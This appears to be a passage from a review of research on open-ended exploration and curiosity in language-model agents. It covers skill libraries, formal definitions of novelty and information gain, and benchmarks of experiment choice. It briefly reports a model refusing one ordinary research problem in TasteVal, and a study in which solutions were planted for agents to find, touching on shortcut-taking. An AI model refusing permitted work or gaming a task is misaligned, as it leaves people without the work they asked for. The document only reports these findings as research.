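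In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), the language model writes skills, which are short programs that each test for success and name the earlier skills to use if something is missing. For example, "make a stone pickaxe" can call "mine stone". In Craftax-classic, the agent's median success rate across the game's achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM. The mean success rates were closer, at 67.2% for CODE-SHARP, about 39% for OMNI and about 40% for ELLM, because even CODE-SHARP's agent was poor at some achievements.

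In a longer run in Craftax, CODE-SHARP built up about 90 skills. One skill rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of the light in a dark mine, and another for placing a torch there. Alternating between the two made the agent explore the mine, though neither skill mentions exploring. The game has no recipe for this strategy, so it is a better candidate for a discovery than an iron pickaxe. But the model had access to the game's source code, and Bornemann and colleagues found that when it had less information about the environment, the results depended heavily on its knowledge from pretraining.

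### New to whom?

Hughes and colleagues offer a definition of open-endedness that makes the disagreement over Voyager easier to state. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or tools, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

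- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A series is novel if, whenever the observer stopped learning, something harder to predict would still lie ahead. It is learnable if seeing more of it makes the rest easier to predict. A screen of static is not novel once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

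Whether the results count as new depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse would never understand the designs, and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by them and could learn from them.

Whether Voyager's discoveries count as new also depends on the observer. Someone who had never seen Minecraft could not guess from watching the agent collect its first few logs that it would later make a furnace and a compass, and each item would help them understand the next. A regular player would find almost none of this surprising. The 63 items were new to the agent's record, but they were hardly new to GPT-4, which chose them, insofar as its training had already covered the recipes.

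Even for the newcomer, the surprises would end when the agent ran out of items. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time limit. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. Voyager is also finitely open-ended for a newcomer to Minecraft, and the size of the game sets the limit.

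The definition also supports their doubts about models trained on a fixed body of text, since an observer who can model that text eventually has nothing left to learn. But a model's output also depends on its prompt. They think the model could keep combining concepts in new ways if the prompt keeps bringing in new results and something outside the model checks its ideas. OMNI-EPIC's archive and robot are an early attempt at this setup.

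### Human taste and future progress

A critic could still expect these systems to stay close to what people already like. A model that learned what counts as interesting from human writing may keep proposing the same kinds of task, and other models trained on similar text may propose them too.

OMNI-EPIC provides some evidence about repetition by a single model. Faldor and colleagues placed its tasks on a grid according to their descriptions and code, with similar tasks close together, and counted the filled cells. The tasks filled significantly fewer cells without the archive, and also fewer when the researchers stopped asking for interesting tasks and removed the check. A record of past work and a request for something different can reduce repetition. But the grid compares only text and code, so tasks that a player would find very similar could still count as different. The experiment also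 used no measure of interest independent of human taste.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who doubt that human taste suits a machine, proposed such a measure in May 2026. They define interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect to make in future, where compression means finding a shorter program that reproduces the same data. For example, a long table of planetary positions takes much less space to store once someone has found the law that the planets follow.

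Suppose B is what the learner has stored so far and o is a new object. Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the two into one string, x = Bo, and write Kʳ(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps of computation. As r grows, Kʳ(x) can only stay the same or fall, and each fall is a breakthrough. The object is interesting if the learner can expect Kʳ(x) to fall further with more computation than it has already used. Random noise never produces a breakthrough. An object can also be interesting because it helps compress B, as a new observation might reveal a pattern in old ones.

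The learner can use its own record to predict those breakthroughs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove, under certain assumptions about which data are likely, that expected progress shrinks exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. They report that experiments with three simple kinds of computer program confirmed the pattern. A learner should therefore favour subjects in which it has recently made breakthroughs.

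This definition doesn't depend on what people enjoy, so it could in principle lead a machine to subjects that would bore them. But it is far from being a method for choosing tasks. Finding the shortest program for any sizeable body of data takes far too much computation, and the experiments did not involve an agent deciding what to do in a world. The rule about recent progress could also lead a learner to abandon a hard problem shortly before a breakthrough.

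### A result new to the world

Language models have since produced results that nobody had before. Hughes and colleagues pointed to FunSearch, which found new results in pure mathematics by using a language model to rewrite programs over many generations. More strikingly, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...").

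The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n evenly spaced points has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has nearly 2n. Some arrangements have slightly more, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that none has many more. The model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

This result was new to everyone, including the mathematicians who knew the subject best. It refutes the strong form of the objection, that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people have already written. Voyager's narrow range is therefore due more to the game it played and the models of 2023 than to any general limit on what such models can find.

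The result on Erdős's problem is much weaker evidence about whether a model can choose worthwhile goals, because Erdős had posed the problem and eighty years of attention from mathematicians had marked it as important. A proof can also be checked without relying on taste, but there is no equivalent test of whether a problem proposed by a model was worth solving.

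## Is choosing goals with a pretrained model curiosity at all?

An agent can pick its own goals, and even reach new results, without being curious in Schmidhuber's sense. Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argued in November 2026 that this is true of current language-model agents, which they say sample possibilities without investigating them.

Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Engineers can vary its output by making its choices more random, having it try several lines of reasoning, or adding documents to its input, but none of these changes the function.

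Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. If it generates various hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes, it is only sampling. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the most informative experiment, and use the result to choose the next one.

### Five requirements

They list five requirements for a curious agent and, for four of them, propose tests that do not require knowing how the agent works inside.

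| Requirement | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the outcome |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions because of what it observes during the episode | Compare its errors on unseen cases with those of an agent that did not get the observations |
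| Act to learn | Choose actions that it expects to improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value for the task, and check that it prefers the informative one only while its intrinsic reward is switched on |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its input | Clear the input, and check that accuracy survives if the stored memory remains but not if that is erased too |
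| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None |

An agent that meets the first four requirements is curious about a subject someone else has given it. The last requirement applies only to open-ended curiosity. If nobody has tested a system whose workings are hidden, Amayuelas and colleagues would say only that its curiosity "has not been demonstrated".

The wording about surroundings excludes some methods that are already called curiosity. Several training methods for language models give a "curiosity" bonus for unusual responses, measured by how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. This can usefully broaden a search, but a model can assign low probability to its wording of an answer and still predict exactly what its environment will do.

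Voyager fails for a different reason. Its growing library changes what it can do next, but it never predicts how the game will respond and then scores the prediction, so it has no record of where its understanding is poor and nothing steers it toward those areas. It would try an action just to learn how the game works only if GPT-4 proposed that as a task.

The same standard separates ELLM from OMNI. ELLM rewards its agent for matching suggestions, whether or not the agent learns anything from them. OMNI directs practice to tasks where the agent is improving, and the improvement stays in the agent's weights. But the agent is improving its success at tasks, so OMNI qualifies only if a success rate counts as a prediction about the environment. Even then, OMNI's measure of learning progress fits the definition best, and that measure needs no language model.

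### The reply from in-context learning

The strongest reply is that a language model's predictions do improve as it observes more. After seeing twenty results from an unfamiliar machine, a model will often predict the next result better than it could have predicted the first. This is in-context learning, in which the model adjusts to its current input without any change to its weights. Some researchers describe it as implicit Bayesian inference, because the model behaves as if it were narrowing down a set of hypotheses.

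Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can satisfy the requirements to predict and to update. But they argue that in-context learning alone gives the agent no reason to choose actions that would improve its predictions, and that the improvement disappears when the observations no longer fit in the input. They add that prompting or sampling differently can't solve either problem.

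That last claim seems too strong for a complete agent. An agent that writes its conclusions to a file and rereads them later could pass their own retention test, which lets it keep stored memory. They grant elsewhere that a memory-based system could qualify, although they expect its limited input to hold it back. ADAM's tests in Minecraft also show that a program around a frozen model can make it run informative experiments. An agent with fixed weights could therefore still be curious, depending on whether something in the whole system connects its predictions to its choice of actions.

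### Measuring information gain

One way to make that connection would be to reward an agent according to how much a language model learns in context from each observation. This would avoid the repeated retraining that makes learning progress compute-intensive to measure. Elmoznino and colleagues studied whether the model's predictions are enough to calculate such a reward.

Let θ stand for the unknown facts that determine how an environment behaves, such as the secret code in the game Mastermind, and let s be a new observation. The information gain, I(s; θ | history), is the average amount that seeing s reduces uncertainty about θ, given everything the agent has already seen. It can be written as

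I(s; θ | history) = H(s | history) − H(s | history, θ)

where H is entropy, the average surprisal. The first term measures how unpredictable the observation is to the agent. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew θ.

Suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked. The result of pushing it has an entropy of 1 bit for an agent that doesn't know which it is and 0 for someone who does, so the agent gains 1 bit of information by pushing. A pixel set at random by a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit for both of them, so the agent gains 0 bits by observing it.

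A language model's predictions give the first term, but the second requires knowing θ. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from finitely many of an in-context learner's predictions, even predictions made with parts of the history hidden, has an average equal to the information gain in every environment. They constructed two environments in which the reward has the same average but the information gain differs, so the average can't match the information gain in both.

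A more basic problem with classic learning progress is that it needs the model to predict something again after seeing it. An in-context learner only predicts what comes next, and by then the environment has changed. Elmoznino and colleagues instead hide one observation and measure how much worse the model predicts everything that follows. This also fails in general, because seeing where a ball is helps predict where it will be a moment later, even for someone who already knows all the physics. The agent would earn a reward without learning anything about how balls move.

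Both methods work better when an action does not change the state in which the next one is taken. In Mastermind, the feedback depends only on the guess and the code, so one can ask the model to predict the result of repeating a guess. For settings like this, Elmoznino and colleagues proved that the hiding method underestimates information gain on average and learning progress overestimates it, and that both errors shrink towards zero over long runs.

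They also trained agents on these rewards. In a version of Mastermind where one colour gave scrambled feedback, an agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while agents trained on the other two rewards still found informative guesses.

The impossibility proof is narrower than it may seem. It assumes an idealised learner whose predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly, while large language models are often poorly calibrated. It shows that some error exists, but not that the error is big enough to mislead an agent. It also excludes environments whose rules involve no chance, where the second term is zero and ordinary surprise therefore equals the information gain on average. The positive results also call for caution, because the experiments used small models trained for each environment, not general language models.

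### Agents that overlook what they find

An agent must notice something unexpected before it can investigate it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, where agents type commands to do everyday digital chores such as managing messages and calendars, the researchers added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". In two benchmarks of command-line and programming tasks, they put the solution in a file in the agent's working folder.

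| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |

The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had fine-tuned. None was among the leading models of late 2026. They had room to improve with help, since gpt-oss-120b solved only about 40% of the AppWorld tasks by itself.

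Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents that saw the solution left it alone because they suspected a trap or preferred to do the work themselves. They had a language model classify the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 in these runs. It found no case of suspicion, and an explicit preference for working independently in at most 5% of the runs on any benchmark. Usually the reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing. But the classifier could judge only what the agents wrote down.

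Prompting and extra reasoning both made the agent more likely to use a solution it had discovered. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Prompting it at the moment of discovery to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised this to 53%. The agent was evidently able to use what it found, but often didn't unless prompted. Three attempts to train a model to do so unprompted failed.

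Engländer and colleagues call the missing quality "environmental curiosity", but ignoring a planted answer is weak evidence about curiosity. An agent trying only to raise its score would also open the file, and a curious student might leave an answer sheet unread. The experiment shows more directly that these agents often failed to change their plans after seeing something useful. A better test of curiosity would be to plant something puzzling but useless for the task and check whether the agent uses a spare step to examine it.

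### Adding a drive to learn

Two systems from 2025 combine a pretrained model with a reward based on prediction. Amayuelas and colleagues cite both as examples of how to meet the requirements other than choosing what to investigate.

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) has three parts. A language model called the Statistician predicts what each action will do, guided by a written list of hypotheses. A second language model, the Scientist, proposes changes to the list, and the system tends to keep changes that make recent observations more probable. The Experimenter, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, earns a reward for finding events that the Statistician predicts badly. These events give the Scientist evidence against the current hypotheses, which it then has to improve.

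They tested this in a text game where water makes seeds grow, and grown plants feed young animals. Without any hypotheses, the Statistician's top three predictions never included the right result of watering a seed. With hypotheses from WorldLLM, they included it in 74% of cases on average. For feeding a large animal, the rate rose from 0 to 29%, and for feeding a small one, only to 2%.

Rewarding learning progress on individual events worked much worse than rewarding prediction error. The measurements of progress were noisy, and the agent mostly collected trivial events such as walking onto an object. Rewarding prediction error also favoured the most complex events, because in this game they have the longest descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. That advantage might not carry over to other worlds.

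The hypotheses were also less general than they looked. When Levy and colleagues changed how the game worded its observations, accuracy on all the growing and feeding events fell back to zero. Many hypotheses included examples in the old wording.

WorldLLM improves only through text added to the prompt, without changing the weights of either of its language models. Amayuelas and colleagues still accept it as an example of task-driven curiosity. This supports the in-context learning reply, provided that something like the Experimenter searches for the model's mistakes.

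Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, use a pretrained model's taste more directly. An agent first explores by seeking uncertainty, and GPT-4 compares pairs of images from that exploration and picks the more interesting one. These choices train a reward function, which a new agent's world model learns to predict. The new agent's reward is

reward = interest + β × uncertainty

where uncertainty is the disagreement among several predictors of what will happen next. The weight β is small in dull situations, so the agent heads for somewhere interesting. Once it gets there β increases, and the agent tries things whose results it can't yet predict.

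In a dungeon game, SENSEI's agent picked up keys and opened locked doors and chests more often than an agent driven by uncertainty alone. Its world model also helped a later agent learn the game's tasks faster. On a simulated desk, the uncertainty-driven robot mostly stretched its arm, while SENSEI's robot handled most of the objects more often.

Without the uncertainty reward, the agent would carry the key to the chest and then hover there without opening it, because GPT-4's judgements made standing at a chest with a key rewarding and opening the chest ended the episode. Sancaktar and colleagues conclude that the agent needs both rewards. However, GPT-4 made its judgements before the main exploration began, so the agent could not use what it learned to revise its idea of what was interesting.

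Prediction-based rewards can also achieve a lot without a language model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. Rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best overall. In Craftax-classic, before any practice aimed at the game's own reward, the best combination reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on that reward.

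### Choosing experiments

The best behavioural evidence against the critics comes from machine-learning research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, ran them and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

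Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model with a score of 2 would need 20 hours to match a result that took the best expert 40. Opus 5.5 refused one of the problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed its score.

This bears mainly on the requirement to act to learn, because someone with limited compute does better by choosing experiments that teach them something. The evidence is indirect, because the models were pursuing a high score and may have picked experiments they expected to score well rather than ones they expected to learn from. Knowledge from pretraining also helps a researcher start with a good method. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering the model experiments of similar value for the score and checking whether it chooses the more informative one.

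Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly. They showed models 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. Newer models did better, and the best closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. In another test, they kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran. It then commonly wrote down in advance its numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. This is close to the behaviour the critics find missing, and it required no change to the model's weights. The gain in efficiency was too uncertain to be conclusive.

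The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. An agent that mistakes random variation for a finding has a mild form of the noisy-TV problem.

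TasteVal gives every model its problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose what to investigate. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Six models proposed research based on the literature available in 2025, and over 90,000 of their proposals were compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But a good idea that nobody pursued that year would count as a miss, so the benchmark could penalise a model for being original.
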